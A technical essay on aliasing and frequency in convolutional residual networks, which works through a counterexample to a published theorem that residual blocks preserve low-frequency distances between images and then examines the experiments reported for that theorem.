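The two waves start 2.83 units apart and end up identical. This is aliasing, the effect that makes wheels in films appear to turn backwards. The Nyquist limit is half the sampling rate, and samples determine a signal if all its frequencies are below that limit. Eight samples have a limit of 4 cycles, and the four that remain have a limit of 2. A wave above the new limit has the same values at the remaining samples as the wave equally far below it, so 3 cycles becomes indistinguishable from 1.

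Coarse differences survive and fine ones disappear only if a low-pass filter removes everything above the new limit before decimation. In this example, plain decimation removes the whole difference between the two waves, even though half of their squared distance lies at 1 cycle, below the limit. It also keeps the 3-cycle wave distinct from uniform grey (1, 0, −1, 0 against four zeros), even though that difference consists entirely of fine detail.

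### Blurring first changes which signals merge

Smith and colleagues add such a filter to their networks before every decimation. They use Zhang's BlurPool, which replaces each sample with a weighted average of its neighbourhood and then decimates. The weights are often 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4.

| Wave | Plain decimation | Perfect low-pass filter first | Blur with weights 1, 2, 1 first |
|---|---|---|---|
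| 1 cycle | 1, 0, −1, 0 | 1, 0, −1, 0 | 0.85, 0, −0.85, 0 |
| 3 cycles | 1, 0, −1, 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0.15, 0, −0.15, 0 |

A perfect filter removes the 3-cycle wave, so that wave merges with uniform grey instead of with the 1-cycle wave. The practical blur only weakens it, so the 1-cycle wave still has exactly the same output as a 3-cycle wave, but one 5.8 times as strong. Photographs usually have weaker fine waves than coarse ones, so this merger should be rarer than the original one.

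Blurring doesn't reduce the amount of merging. Under plain decimation from eight samples to four, two signals merge if they agree at the four positions that remain, so the other four samples can differ freely. With a blur, the four outputs give four linear equations in eight unknowns, so at least four dimensions are still free. Smith and colleagues make the same count for any linear map that halves the number of samples. The blur does improve the choice of what to lose. *Frequency Pooling* (2021) proves that keeping only the low frequencies is the best anti-aliased way to shrink a signal if the aim is to reconstruct the original.

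Zhang instead wanted to stop a network's output from changing when an image moves by a pixel. Max-pooling the signal 0, 0, 1, 1, 0, 0, 1, 1 with windows of two and stride 2 gives 0, 1, 0, 1, but shifting the signal by one sample first gives 1, 1, 1, 1. Blurring after taking the maxima, but before discarding every second value, changes these outputs to 0.5, 1, 0.5, 1 and 0.75, 0.75, 0.75, 0.75, which reduces the Euclidean distance between them from 1.41 to 0.5.

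The loss of detail did little harm to classification. Blurring raised the ImageNet accuracy of ResNet-50, a widely used 50-layer network, by 0.7 to 0.9 percentage points, while doubling the number of layers raised it by 1.2. On CIFAR-10, a plain convolutional network gave two randomly shifted copies of an image the same label 88.1% of the time. A wider blur raised this to 96.3% and increased accuracy from 91.6% to 93.2%. When the training data included shifted images, accuracy fell slightly, from 93.4% to 93.1%. Zhang did not test novelty detection, where the discarded detail could matter more.

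Standard residual networks have no such filter, so the frequency account describes the modified networks more directly. A standard network may still learn some of the filtering during training, since its convolutions can learn to blur. *Fix your downsampling ASAP!* (2023) recounts evidence that networks trained to resist small alterations designed to fool them, called adversarial changes, have less aliasing in their shrinking layers than ordinary networks.

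### Extra channels can hold the lost detail

These examples have a single channel, but networks usually add channels as they drop positions. Suppose a strided convolution has two filters, one that copies the sample at each position it visits and one that copies the sample to its right. Eight samples become two channels of four numbers. The 1-cycle and 3-cycle waves still agree in the first channel, but in the second the 1-cycle wave gives 0.71, −0.71, −0.71, 0.71 and the 3-cycle wave gives the same numbers with opposite signs, so the two waves are still 2.83 apart. To tell whether merging is unavoidable, we therefore have to count all the numbers in a layer, across both positions and channels.

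| Stage | Wide ResNet on CIFAR-10 | ResNet-50 on ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Input image | 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 | 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 |
| Last spatial map | 8 × 8 × 640 = 40,960 | 7 × 7 × 2,048 = 100,352 |
| After global averaging | 640 | 2,048 |

The last spatial map of the Wide ResNet holds 13 times as many numbers as the image, so the theorem does not rule out that the network is bi-Lipschitz up to that point. The theorem applies only once global averaging reduces the map to 640 numbers. Smith and colleagues state that models with downsampling layers cannot be bi-Lipschitz, which is too broad if it refers to the map before averaging. In ResNet-50, the last map holds a third fewer numbers than the image, so some merging must happen before the averaging.

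A large map can still lose information, because its channels may repeat one another, but it can also keep enough detail for a demanding task. *Scaling the Scattering Transform* (2017) replaced the early layers of a network with fixed wavelet filters, which respond to short waves within a small patch of the image. The filters turned each ImageNet photograph into a 28 × 28 map with 651 channels, or 510,384 numbers, 3.4 times as many as in the image. A residual network trained on these maps left the correct class out of its five best guesses for 11.4% of images, compared with 11.1% for a standard network with a similar number of weights.

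Smith notes in a footnote that the proofs assume the shortcut in a shrinking block only averages and decimates, whereas standard networks also mix channels there with learned weights. Smith expects this mixing to duplicate information and make collapse less likely, but finds this hard to prove. The single-channel analysis may therefore overstate how much information strided convolutions lose.

### What global averaging does to a guarantee

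Global averaging replaces each channel of the last map with its mean. Apart from a constant factor, the mean is the coefficient of the uniform wave, so every other frequency in the map is lost. *FcaNet* (2020) derives the equivalent result for the cosine transform, a relative of the Fourier transform, but it studies averaging inside a network, where the means are used to compute a weight for each channel. *Multifractal Recalibration of Neural Networks for Medical Imaging Segmentation* (2025) explains that *FcaNet* addresses the loss by assigning different frequencies to different groups of channels.

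Suppose the 8 × 8 maps of two images are guaranteed to differ by 8 units. If the difference is the same at every position of each channel, the averaged features differ by 1 unit, because averaging 64 positions divides the length of a constant difference by √64. If the difference sums to zero in every channel, the averaged features are identical. This happens, for example, when the channels respond as strongly to an object in the top left of one image as to the same object in the bottom right of the other. A lower bound on the distance between spatial maps therefore doesn't guarantee any distance between the averaged features.

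The theorem of Smith and colleagues on low-frequency distances covers the spatial map but not the averaging after it. With a total decimation factor of 4, the map of a 32-pixel image can represent waves of up to 4 cycles per axis, and averaging lowers that limit to zero. Extending the same reasoning to the averaging could guarantee only that differences in the images' average brightness and colour survive. A detector could avoid the problem by reading the whole spatial map, but it would then have to model 64 times as many numbers.

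Classifiers recognise 1,000 kinds of object from averaged features, so those features contain more than average colour. Information about finer structure must therefore reach the average in another way.

### Input frequency is not feature frequency

The main objection to the frequency account is that a wave in the image may have a different frequency in the feature map. A convolution can strengthen or weaken a wave but can't change its frequency, while a ReLU can change it even in the simplest striped pattern.

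| Pattern | Values | Average | Values after ReLU | Average after ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain grey | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0 |
| Stripes | 1, −1, 1, −1 | 0 | 1, 0, 1, 0 | 0.5 |
| Shifted stripes | −1, 1, −1, 1 | 0 | 0, 1, 0, 1 | 0.5 |

Without the ReLU, averaging gives both sets of stripes the same output as plain grey. With the ReLU, both sets produce 0.5 and grey produces 0, so the lowest possible frequency still shows that the finest possible texture is present. It doesn't show the stripes' exact position, since both sets produce the same value.

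The same mechanism separates the four-pixel images P and Q, which differ only in their checkerboard coefficient (−1 in P and 5 in Q). A filter that passes only the checkerboard, followed by a ReLU and averaging, gives 0.25 for P and 1.25 for Q. A third image, with 9 and 5 in its top row and 3 and 1 in its bottom row, has the same coarse waves and a checkerboard coefficient of +1. It also gives 0.25, so this feature merges it with P. The feature responds to the strength of the fine pattern and loses only its sign, although decimation alone would suggest that all three images merge.

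Zhang places the blur after the ReLU, which leaves both sets of stripes at 0.5. *Shift-tolerant Perceptual Similarity Metric* (2022) places it before the ReLU, where it would cancel the stripes in this example. No convolution filter before the blur would prevent this, because its output would still be stripes of the same frequency around a constant level.

A ReLU can also move coarse differences between images into high frequencies, where a later low-pass filter would remove them. For example, the dark stripes −1, −3, −1, −3 differ by a uniform 2 from the brighter stripes 1, −1, 1, −1. After a ReLU, the dark stripes become 0, 0, 0, 0 and the brighter ones become 1, 0, 1, 0, so half of the squared difference is now in the alternating pattern. *Anti-aliasing Deep Image Classifiers using Novel Depth Adaptive Blurring and Activation Function* (2021) found more high-frequency energy in the deeper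 feature maps of all three networks it analysed.

### Phase collapse

The loss of position in the stripe example has a more general form. A wavelet filter built from complex numbers produces a coefficient with a size and a phase at each place in the image. The size measures how strong a pattern is, and the phase gives its exact position. Shifting the image slightly rotates the phase and leaves the size almost unchanged. Guth, Zarka and Mallat (2022), in *Phase Collapse in Neural Networks*, use the term phase collapse for keeping the size and discarding the phase. They show that ReLUs can do this with ordinary real-valued filters, because for any complex coefficient z,

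$$|z|=\frac12\int_{-\pi}^{\pi}\mathrm{ReLU}\!\left(\mathrm{Re}\left(e^{-i\alpha}z\right)\right)d\alpha .$$

Each angle α corresponds to a copy of the filter with its stripes shifted. The outputs of four copies, spaced a quarter of a cycle apart, add up to between 1 and 1.41 times |z|. A network can therefore approximate phase collapse with four channels and a layer that sums them. Filters in the first layer of AlexNet, an early image network, come in pairs that differ mainly in phase.

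Guth and colleagues tested whether phase collapse accounts for classification accuracy by building a network from fixed wavelets and learned mixtures of channels. Its only nonlinear step replaced each complex coefficient z with its size |z|, which discards the phase. The network's error on CIFAR-10 was 11.7%. Replacing this step with functions that reduce the size but preserve the phase raised the error to between 36.7% and 40.7%. In a standard ResNet-18 without bias terms, trained on ImageNet, the error was 32.6% with ReLUs, 35.3% with absolute values, which discard the sign, and 44.6% to 50.0% with functions that preserve the sign. Discarding phase or sign therefore helps a network separate classes, so training for accuracy encourages a form of collapse that preserves the strength of fine textures.

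This works well for detecting a novel image with an unfamiliar texture, but much less well when the image arranges familiar fine patterns in a new way. *Phase Harmonic Correlations and Convolutional Neural Networks* (2018) notes that randomly flipping the signs of an image's wavelet coefficients, without changing their sizes, destroys the image's geometric structure. Position also matters when the output is a value for every pixel. In *Phase-Aware Wavelet-Based-Scattering Encoder-Decoder for Dense Predictions* (2026), preserving phase improved results on such a task by 1.03 decibels, and the paper explains that phase encodes an edge's orientation and which side is brighter.

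Real networks don't have to discard all phase. When Guth and colleagues added connections that preserve the coefficients' phase, the CIFAR-10 error fell from 11.7% to 7.7%, below the 8.8% of a standard 20-layer residual network. They attribute the gain to information about where features are. Several channels together can also encode position even if each one discards it. *Phase Harmonic Correlations and Convolutional Neural Networks* shows that a few correlations between rectified coefficients can be enough to approximately recover a signal if most of its wavelet coefficients are near zero. Classification errors don't measure how much information about position a trained network retains, because two networks with equal accuracy may merge different images.

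## A theorem that residual networks keep low-frequency distances, and where it fails

A network with fewer features than pixels must merge some images, so it cannot preserve every difference between them. Smith and colleagues argue that, under certain conditions, every residual block keeps a fixed fraction of the low-frequency distance between two inputs, but one step of their proof is wrong. Two four-sample signals can meet the conditions and still lose the coarse difference between them. If the claim were true, it would help explain why distance-aware detectors work on features that cannot be bi-Lipschitz. A weaker guarantee holds, but it covers few networks in use.

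### What the theorem promises

Let H be an ideal low-pass filter with cutoff u. Let f(x) = x + g(x) be a residual block whose learned branch g consists of convolutions, ReLUs and batch normalisation. The theorem assumes that the layers of g keep its Lipschitz constant L below 1, and that low frequencies dominate the difference between the two signals entering each ReLU. It concludes that

$$\lVert Hf(x)-Hf(y)\rVert \;\ge\; (1-L)\,\lVert Hx-Hy\rVert .$$

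This bound has the same form as the residual bound on whole distances, but it includes only low frequencies on both sides. Filtering cannot lengthen a difference, so the full distance between the two feature maps is at least as large as the left-hand side. A detector that uses the feature map could therefore rely on the bound.

Low-frequency dominance means that the sizes of the Fourier coefficients of x − y, ignoring their phases, have a total in the low band at least as large as in any other band of equal width. For images, the bands are rectangles of frequencies. The four-pixel image P and its brighter copy meet the condition because they differ only in the uniform wave. The theorem does not cover P and Q, which differ only in the checkerboard.

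The cutoff is the highest frequency in the image divided by the network's total stride. The Wide ResNet for CIFAR-10 has two layers of stride 2, so its total stride is 4 and its cutoff is 16/4 = 4 cycles. ResNet-50 on ImageNet has a total stride of 32 and a cutoff of 112/32 = 3.5 cycles. Its final map can therefore represent only 49 of the 50,176 waves in one colour channel of a photograph, about 0.1%. For the CIFAR-10 network the share is 64 of 1,024, or 6%. Smith suggests using this formula to design networks. If the highest frequency that matters in a domain is known, the formula gives the largest total stride that preserves it.

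If an ideal low-pass filter preceded each decimation, all frequencies below the cutoff would reach the final map. The bound for single blocks would then extend to a network that downsamples its feature maps, with the fractions (1 − L) multiplied across blocks.

### How the proof works

The proof follows the difference between two inputs through the branch, one component at a time. A convolution multiplies each frequency by its own factor and doesn't mix frequencies. With several channels, the factor is a small matrix that mixes the channels at that frequency. The layer's Lipschitz constant is the size of the largest factor, so a constant below 1 means the layer shrinks the difference at every frequency, including the low ones. The separation between frequencies is exact if the convolution wraps around at the edges of the image, as the proof assumes. Most networks pad the edges with zeros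 instead, which mixes frequencies slightly. Batch normalisation multiplies each channel by a number, which scales all frequencies equally, and adds a constant, which cancels in the difference.

A ReLU does mix frequencies. It multiplies the signal by a mask that is 1 where the signal is positive and 0 elsewhere, and multiplying two signals sample by sample is equivalent to convolving their spectra. Let X and M be the spectra of the signal and the mask, scaled so that the coefficient at frequency zero is the average. The output of the ReLU then has the coefficients

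$$Z_k=\sum_j M_j\,X_{k-j},$$

where the frequencies wrap around. Every output frequency can receive a contribution from every input frequency. Two inputs can also have different masks. Smith handles this by moving in a straight line from one input to the other and using the mask at the point where the masked difference is longest.

The central lemma, that a convolution can only spread out a dominant band, is correct. For example, convolving the sizes 4, 1, 1, 1, in which frequency zero dominates, with the weights 0.7, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 lowers frequency zero to 0.7 × 4 + 0.1 × 3 = 3.1 and raises each of the others to 1.3. In general, convolving with non-negative weights that add up to 1 replaces a band's total with a weighted average of the totals of equally wide bands. None of those totals exceeds the dominant band's, so the average can't either.

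The proof then applies the lemma to the ReLU. If the ReLU increases neither the low band's share of the difference nor the difference's total length, it cannot increase the low-frequency part. The convolutions shrink that part further, so the low-frequency difference between g(x) and g(y) is at most L‖Hx − Hy‖. Subtracting this bound from ‖Hx − Hy‖ by the reverse triangle inequality gives the theorem.

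### Conditions that must hold at every layer

Smith stresses that low frequencies must dominate the differences between intermediate feature maps as well as the input images. A convolution can destroy this dominance even if its Lipschitz constant is below 1. Suppose a difference has a coefficient of 3 at a low frequency and 1 at a high one, and a convolution with a Lipschitz constant of 0.9 multiplies them by 0.2 and 0.9. The coefficients become 0.6 and 0.9, so the high frequency now dominates. ReLUs also shift the balance toward high frequencies. Mehmeti-Göpel, Hartmann and Wand show in *Ringing ReLUs* that each nonlinear layer creates higher-frequency waves, and that this effect grows with depth but is dampened by residual connections.

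The condition on L excludes detectors that the theorem was supposed to explain, such as the photograph models of van Amersfoort and colleagues, which use a limit of 3. Smith also concedes that the guarantee takes no account of the data. Low frequencies were chosen after the fact, because they are mathematically convenient for convolutional networks.

Smith is more optimistic about dominance itself. The proof allows for any mask, including the worst, so Smith expects the conclusion to hold for many pairs that violate the condition. This assumes that dominance is sufficient.

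### How fine detail enters the low band

A formula for the ReLU gives reason to doubt this. Kechris, Dan and colleagues (2024) write it in *DC is all you need* as

$$\mathrm{ReLU}(x)=\tfrac12\left(x+|x|\right).$$

The ReLU's output is half the original signal, with its frequencies intact, plus half its absolute value, which is never negative and so raises the average. A cosine wave of amplitude b has an average of zero, but after the ReLU its average is b/π, or about 0.32b, whatever its frequency. For a mixture of waves, the average after the ReLU depends on all of them. Kechris and colleagues passed waves of about 3, 5 and 10 hertz through an untrained network, which consisted of a single random filter two samples long, followed by a ReLU and global averaging. The filter weakened each frequency by a different amount, so the averages alone were enough to tell the three groups apart.

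The absolute value also creates new waves. *Image classification in frequency domain with 2SReLU* (2020) finds that a ReLU weakens a sine wave and adds waves at even multiples of its frequency. *Spectral Tail Auxiliary Learning for AI-Generated Image Detection* (2026) proves that a polynomial of degree d multiplies a signal's highest frequency by exactly d. The next filters determine whether the new waves survive. In Kechris and colleagues' toy networks, layers that repeatedly took differences between neighbouring samples filled the whole spectrum, whereas layers that averaged neighbours kept the signal in a low band.

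In a sampled signal, some of the new waves appear at low frequencies. If a sine wave's frequency is above a quarter of the sampling rate, its double is above the Nyquist limit and appears as a lower frequency. For example, a wave with 45 cycles in 100 samples has its double at 90, which looks the same as 10 when sampled. The ReLU therefore adds a coarse wave of 10 cycles to this very fine pattern, with about a fifth of the original strength. Whether such additions can outweigh what the ReLU removes from the low band can be calculated.

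### A pair that breaks the theorem

Let x = (10, 10, −10, 10) and y = (7.9, 7.9, −8.1, 7.9). The highest frequency in four samples is 2 cycles, so in a network with a total stride of 4 the cutoff is 0.5 and only the average counts as low-frequency. For the difference x − y = (2.1, 2.1, −1.9, 2.1), the four Fourier coefficients are

- frequency 0: (2.1 + 2.1 − 1.9 + 2.1)/4 = 1.1,
- frequency 1: (2.1 − 2.1i + 1.9 + 2.1i)/4 = 1,
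- frequency 2: (2.1 − 2.1 − 1.9 − 2.1)/4 = −1,
- frequency 3: (2.1 + 2.1i + 1.9 − 2.1i)/4 = 1.

Their sizes are 1.1, 1, 1 and 1, so frequency zero dominates and the condition holds. The ReLU sets the third sample of both signals to zero, which changes the difference to (2.1, 2.1, 0, 2.1). The average of the difference rises from 1.1 to 6.3/4 = 1.575. The proof requires that the ReLU not increase the low-frequency difference, but here the ReLU increases it by 43%.

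A residual block can use this increase to cancel the coarse difference completely. Let g apply the ReLU and then multiply by −0.698, which is a convolution with a single weight. The Lipschitz constant of g is 0.698.

| Signal | Samples for x | Samples for y | Average for x | Average for y | Difference of averages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input | 10, 10, −10, 10 | 7.9, 7.9, −8.1, 7.9 | 5 | 3.9 | 1.1 |
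| After the ReLU | 10, 10, 0, 10 | 7.9, 7.9, 0, 7.9 | 7.5 | 5.925 | 1.575 |
| Block output | 3.02, 3.02, −10, 3.02 | 2.386, 2.386, −8.1, 2.386 | −0.2350 | −0.2357 | 0.0007 |

According to the theorem, at least (1 − 0.698) × 1.1 = 0.332 should remain. The actual remainder is 1.1 − 0.698 × 1.575 = 0.00065, and with the weight set to exactly −44/63 it is zero. A low-pass filter and decimation would then reduce both signals to the same number.

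The same failure occurs in a larger image where every row is the four values repeated eight times to fill 32 pixels. With a total stride of 4, the final map has room for eight neighbouring frequencies along each axis. The nonzero coefficients of the difference are eight frequencies apart, so every band of this width contains at most one of them. The difference is still largest in the low band, by 1.1 to 1, and the same block still cancels it there.

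Ordinary changes in contrast can cause the same increase. ReLU(y) is never smaller than y, so a ReLU raises the average of any signal that contains a negative value. Suppose y has some negative values but a positive average, and x is a copy with more contrast, x = 1.2y. Before the ReLU, the averages differ by 0.2 times the average of y. Afterwards they differ by 0.2 times the average of ReLU(y), which is larger. If only the average counts as low-frequency, the ReLU increases the low-frequency difference for every such pair. Negative values are common because batch normalisation centres the values of each channel and often comes just before the ReLU. However, the block can cancel the difference only if its learned weights also have the right sign and size.

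### The step that goes wrong

The lemma about spreading applies to non-negative numbers, whereas Fourier coefficients have signs and phases. To bridge the gap, the proof treats the size of a convolution as the convolution of the sizes:

$$|M * V| = |M| * |V| ,$$

where V is the spectrum of the difference. Only "≤" is true in general, because terms with opposite signs can cancel. In the example, the mask (1, 1, 0, 1) has the coefficients 0.75, 0.25, −0.25 and 0.25. At frequency zero, the four terms of the convolution all have the same sign and add up to 0.75 × 1.1 + 3 × 0.25 × 1 = 1.575. At frequency 1, they are 0.75, 0.275, −0.25 and −0.25, and add up to only 0.525.

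| | Size at frequency 0 | Size at each other frequency | Share at frequency 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference before the ReLU | 1.1 | 1 | 27% |
| Convolution of the sizes, as in the proof | 1.575 | 1.525 | 26% |
| Actual difference after the ReLU | 1.575 | 0.525 | 50% |

In the middle row, the share of the dominant frequency falls slightly, which is consistent with the lemma. In the actual signal, cancellation removes most of the other frequencies but leaves frequency zero unchanged, so the share of frequency zero nearly doubles.

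The proof has another gap even if nothing cancels. The lemma limits the low band's share of a sum of sizes, but the ReLU's Lipschitz constant limits a sum of squares. Convolving the sizes in the example raises their sum from 4.1 to 6.15, so the low band can grow even if its share falls slightly.

### A weaker bound that holds

A valid guarantee needs no assumption about dominance. Write d = x − y for the difference between the inputs and e = g(x) − g(y) for the difference between the branch outputs. The Lipschitz constant gives ‖e‖ ≤ L‖d‖, and the filter can only shorten e. The reverse triangle inequality then gives

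$$\lVert Hf(x)-Hf(y)\rVert=\lVert Hd+He\rVert\;\ge\;\lVert Hd\rVert-L\,\lVert d\rVert .$$

The theorem subtracts L times the low-frequency part of the difference, but this bound subtracts L times the whole difference, because in the worst case the branch's entire output falls in the low band. The bound is useful only if the low band's share of the distance, ‖Hd‖/‖d‖, exceeds L. If the low band holds 90% of the squared difference, its share of the distance is √0.9 = 0.949. With L = 0.9, at least 0.949 − 0.9 = 0.049 of the whole input distance then survives at low frequencies. When L is 1 or more, such as L = 3, the bound guarantees nothing for any pair of inputs, because the share cannot exceed 1.

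The formula (x + |x|)/2 gives a slightly better bound for a branch with one ReLU between convolutions. Half of the difference after the ReLU is a copy of the difference before it, which contributes only its own low frequencies to the low band. The absolute value also has a Lipschitz constant of 1, so the other half contributes at most ½‖d‖. After the ReLU, the low-frequency difference is therefore at most ½(‖Hd‖ + ‖d‖), and the block keeps at least

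$$\lVert Hd\rVert-\tfrac{L}{2}\left(\lVert Hd\rVert+\lVert d\rVert\right).$$

The counterexample nearly reaches this limit on the ReLU. In pixel distance, ‖Hd‖ is 2.2 and ‖d‖ is 4.104, so the limit is 3.152, and the actual value is 3.150.

The table compares the guarantees for L = 0.9. All entries are fractions of the whole input distance.

| Squared difference in the low band | Original theorem (invalid) | Branch with one ReLU | Any branch |
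|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 0.099 | 0.097 | 0.095 |
| 90% | 0.095 | 0.072 | 0.049 |
| 75% | 0.087 | 0.026 | none |
| 50% | 0.071 | none | none |

The original theorem is almost right when nearly all of the difference is coarse. The gap between its bounds and the valid ones widens as the share of fine detail grows, and at 50% the valid bounds guarantee nothing.

Depth weakens the guarantee further. A chain of n blocks changes its input by a function whose Lipschitz constant is at most (1 + L)ⁿ − 1, so this number replaces L in the bound for any branch. For a pair with 90% of its squared difference in the low band, the guarantee holds for six blocks at L = 0.1 but only one at L = 0.9. A 28-layer Wide ResNet has twelve residual blocks, and L would have to be below 0.057 in each for the guarantee to hold. Blocks that weak can barely alter their input, which makes learning difficult.

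All this assumes the worst case, in which the mask lines up with the difference between the images. If the mask instead keeps half the samples regardless of that difference, the ReLU halves the low-frequency difference on average. A branch with L = 0.9 could then cancel only about 45% of it. This may be why Smith and colleagues found that the theorem's conclusion usually held for trained networks on pairs of real images, even when its conditions failed.

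### Corrections and other theorems

The error remains in Smith's 2022 thesis. Smith split the proof into more lemmas but again moved the sizes inside the convolution, saying that this follows from the definition of convolution. The research group's page for the original paper has no corrected version. Liu and colleagues repeat the conclusion about low frequencies in their review of related work without questioning the proof, but their own method does not depend on the theorem. They say strict distance preservation is impossible in practice and probably undesirable, since a very tight limit on the branch pushes each block toward copying its input.

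Other theorems about ReLU layers bound the whole distance instead of one frequency band. *Globally Injective ReLU Networks* (2020) shows that a layer of filters followed by a ReLU is bi-Lipschitz if, for every input, the filters with non-negative responses are together sensitive to every direction of change. The paper's lower bound contains the factor 1/√(2m), where m is the number of filters, so it loosens as m grows. *Optimal lower Lipschitz bounds for ReLU layers, saturation, and phase retrieval* (2025) removes the dependence on m. It also settles a conjecture that the best lower bound always equals the weakest response of the active filters to a change of length 1.

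A layer with two filters shows why the conjecture fails. The layer turns a number x into ReLU(x) and ReLU(−x). For any nonzero x, exactly one filter is active, and its output changes by as much as x does while x keeps its sign. But the inputs 1 and −1, which are 2 apart, become (1, 0) and (0, 1), which are only √2, or about 1.41, apart. The best lower bound on the ratio of output distance to input distance is therefore 1/√2, or about 0.71.

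To preserve the whole distance, a layer needs at least twice as many outputs as inputs. A filter that responds positively to x responds negatively to −x, so for almost every x the two inputs activate separate groups of filters, and each group must be sensitive to all directions.

More recent designs control the bounds of the whole network directly. In *Monotone, Bi-Lipschitz, and Polyak-Lojasiewicz Networks*, the comparison model for images has three groups of four residual layers. Certifying its bounds required removing batch normalisation from the learned branches and keeping the coefficient c below 1. The lower bound for each group is then (1 − c)⁴, or 0.0001 at c = 0.9. *A provable control of sensitivity of neural networks* (2024) lets the designer set the whole network's upper and lower constants, and combines such a network with the centroid model of van Amersfoort and colleagues. The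 constraint shrank the region of high confidence around the training data. These guarantees cover fine detail as well as coarse structure, so they cannot hold for a feature extractor that outputs fewer numbers than it receives.

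## Random image pairs and searched pairs: two measurements that disagree

No valid guarantee covers the networks in ordinary use, so only measurement can show whether coarse differences survive in them. Smith and colleagues found that residual blocks almost never cancelled the coarse difference between two ordinary images. But when they searched for altered images whose features stay close to those of the original, coarse changes moved the features less than fine ones did, which is the opposite of what their theory predicts.

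### How often low frequencies dominate

The checks used Wide ResNets trained on MNIST (handwritten digits), FashionMNIST (items of clothing) and CIFAR-10. The networks for the first two datasets had 10 layers and were trained with 25 random seeds per setting. The CIFAR-10 networks had 28 layers and were trained with five seeds per setting. The spectral normalisation coefficient ranged from 0.9 to 9, and some networks had no spectral normalisation. To match the proof more closely, Smith and colleagues moved batch normalisation out of the learned branches and replaced the learned shortcuts in shrinking blocks with BlurPool. Coefficients below 1 lowered accuracy slightly. On CIFAR-10, accuracy was 94.5% at 0.9 and 95.8% at 3.

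Smith reports how often the theorem's condition of low-frequency dominance held for the input images and for the feature maps between blocks:

| Dataset | Coefficient | Input images | Successive feature maps |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.9 | 80% | 18, 31, 63, 44% |
| MNIST | none | 80% | 24, 39, 70, 46% |
| FashionMNIST | 0.9 | 86% | 18, 24, 48, 47% |
| FashionMNIST | none | 86% | 24, 25, 53, 47% |
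| CIFAR-10 | 0.9 | 66% | 53, 56, 41, 41, 41, 67, 69, 71, 78, 85, 77, 78, 94% |
| CIFAR-10 | none | 66% | 92, 41, 24, 17, 18, 60, 63, 68, 70, 75, 74, 81, 74% |

Most input images meet the condition, but many feature maps do not. These figures may be too favourable, because Smith describes checking the spectrum of each image or map on its own, whereas the theorem requires dominance in the difference between two of them. The four-pixel images P and Q show that two images can each meet the condition while their difference does not. Smith also plots the spectra of differences between random CIFAR-10 images and between their feature maps. Most of the power in those differences is at low frequencies, but the plot doesn't show what share of pairs strictly satisfy the condition.

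### Nearly every pair passes the contraction check

A residual block outputs x + g(x), so it can cancel a coarse difference between two images only if the branch g produces an equal and opposite one. A pair of images therefore passes the contraction check if the coarse difference produced by the branch is smaller than the one that entered the block. Smith took batches of images, compared them in pairs, and recorded the share that passed.

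| Coefficient | MNIST, first and second positions | FashionMNIST, first and second positions | CIFAR-10, all positions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9, 0.95 or 0.99 | 1.00, 1.00 | 1.00, 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 0.69, 0.96 | 0.98, 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 6 | 0.55, 0.98 | 0.95, 0.92 | 1.00 |
| 9 | 0.61, 0.99 | 1.00, 0.85 | 1.00 |
| none | 0.60, 0.99 | 1.00, 0.86 | 1.00 |

At the later positions in the MNIST and FashionMNIST networks, every pair passed at every setting. The main exception is the first position on MNIST with coefficients above 1 or no normalisation, where results also varied greatly between seeds. Smith calls the uncertainties of 0.26 to 0.31 for those entries standard errors, but the standard error of 25 values between 0 and 1 can't exceed about 0.1. If these are standard deviations, most pairs passed in some of the trained networks and only a few passed in others.

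The paper and the thesis both state the check in two forms that are not equivalent. With H for the low-pass filter, one form applies the filter after the branch:

$$\lVert Hg(x)-Hg(y)\rVert<\lVert Hx-Hy\rVert .$$

The other filters the inputs first and then applies the branch:

$$\lVert g(Hx)-g(Hy)\rVert<\lVert Hx-Hy\rVert .$$

If the Lipschitz constant of g is below 1, g brings any two distinct inputs closer together, including Hx and Hy. The filter-first form therefore holds for every pair whose filtered versions differ, and we can't learn anything about frequencies from a pass. The filter-first form also removes all the fine detail that a ReLU could otherwise turn into a coarse difference.

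This matters a lot for the signals in the counterexample to the theorem, x = (10, 10, −10, 10) and y = (7.9, 7.9, −8.1, 7.9). Their averages are 5 and 3.9, and only the average counts as low-frequency. Let g apply a ReLU and then multiply by −0.9.

| Form of the check | Branch average for x | Branch average for y | Difference | Input difference | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filter last | −6.75 | −5.33 | 1.42 | 1.1 | fails |
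| Filter first | −4.50 | −3.51 | 0.99 | 1.1 | passes |

Released code could show which form produced the published numbers, but Smith and colleagues' page for the paper does not link to any. If they used the filter-first form, the three coefficients below 1 could only have given 1.00. The results for coefficients above 1 and without normalisation are informative under either form, though the filter-first form would still leave out the effect of fine detail.

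Even the filter-last form is a poor measure of how much of a difference survives. With the multiplier of −0.698 from the original counterexample, the pair passes even though the block removes almost the entire coarse difference. A multiplier of +0.9 makes the pair fail, although the branch adds 1.42 to the original 1.1 and so more than doubles the difference. The ratio of the coarse difference after the block to the one before it would measure preservation directly, but the tables don't include it.

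### Unconstrained networks come to pass during training

CIFAR-10 networks with coefficients below 1 satisfied the condition throughout training. Networks with larger coefficients violated it early on, but nearly all pairs satisfied it by the end. Smith has no theoretical explanation for this, since the proof relies on the constraint and suggests that networks without it would violate the condition. The thesis concludes that the Lipschitz constant may matter less in practice than in the proof. The unconstrained networks also detected novel images about as well as the constrained ones.

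Smith suggests that a tight limit may be harmful mainly because it interferes with training, and proposes training without a limit and gradually lowering the coefficient towards the end. The thesis calls this explanation somewhat unlikely. Alternatively, some other property of residual networks may keep their branches weak.

*Residual Alignment* (2023) offers a possible explanation. It examines the Jacobian of each branch, the matrix of the rates of change of every output with respect to every input. The Jacobian's largest singular value is the greatest factor by which the branch stretches a very small change. In trained residual networks, this value scales inversely with depth, so the branches of a deep enough network could be contractions near the data even if nothing in training forces them to be. That would be consistent with the perfect scores of the 28-layer networks and the failures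 of the 10-layer ones. But those networks also differ in width and training data, and a Jacobian describes the effect of tiny changes to one image, whereas two different photographs are far apart.

### How to search for a merged pair

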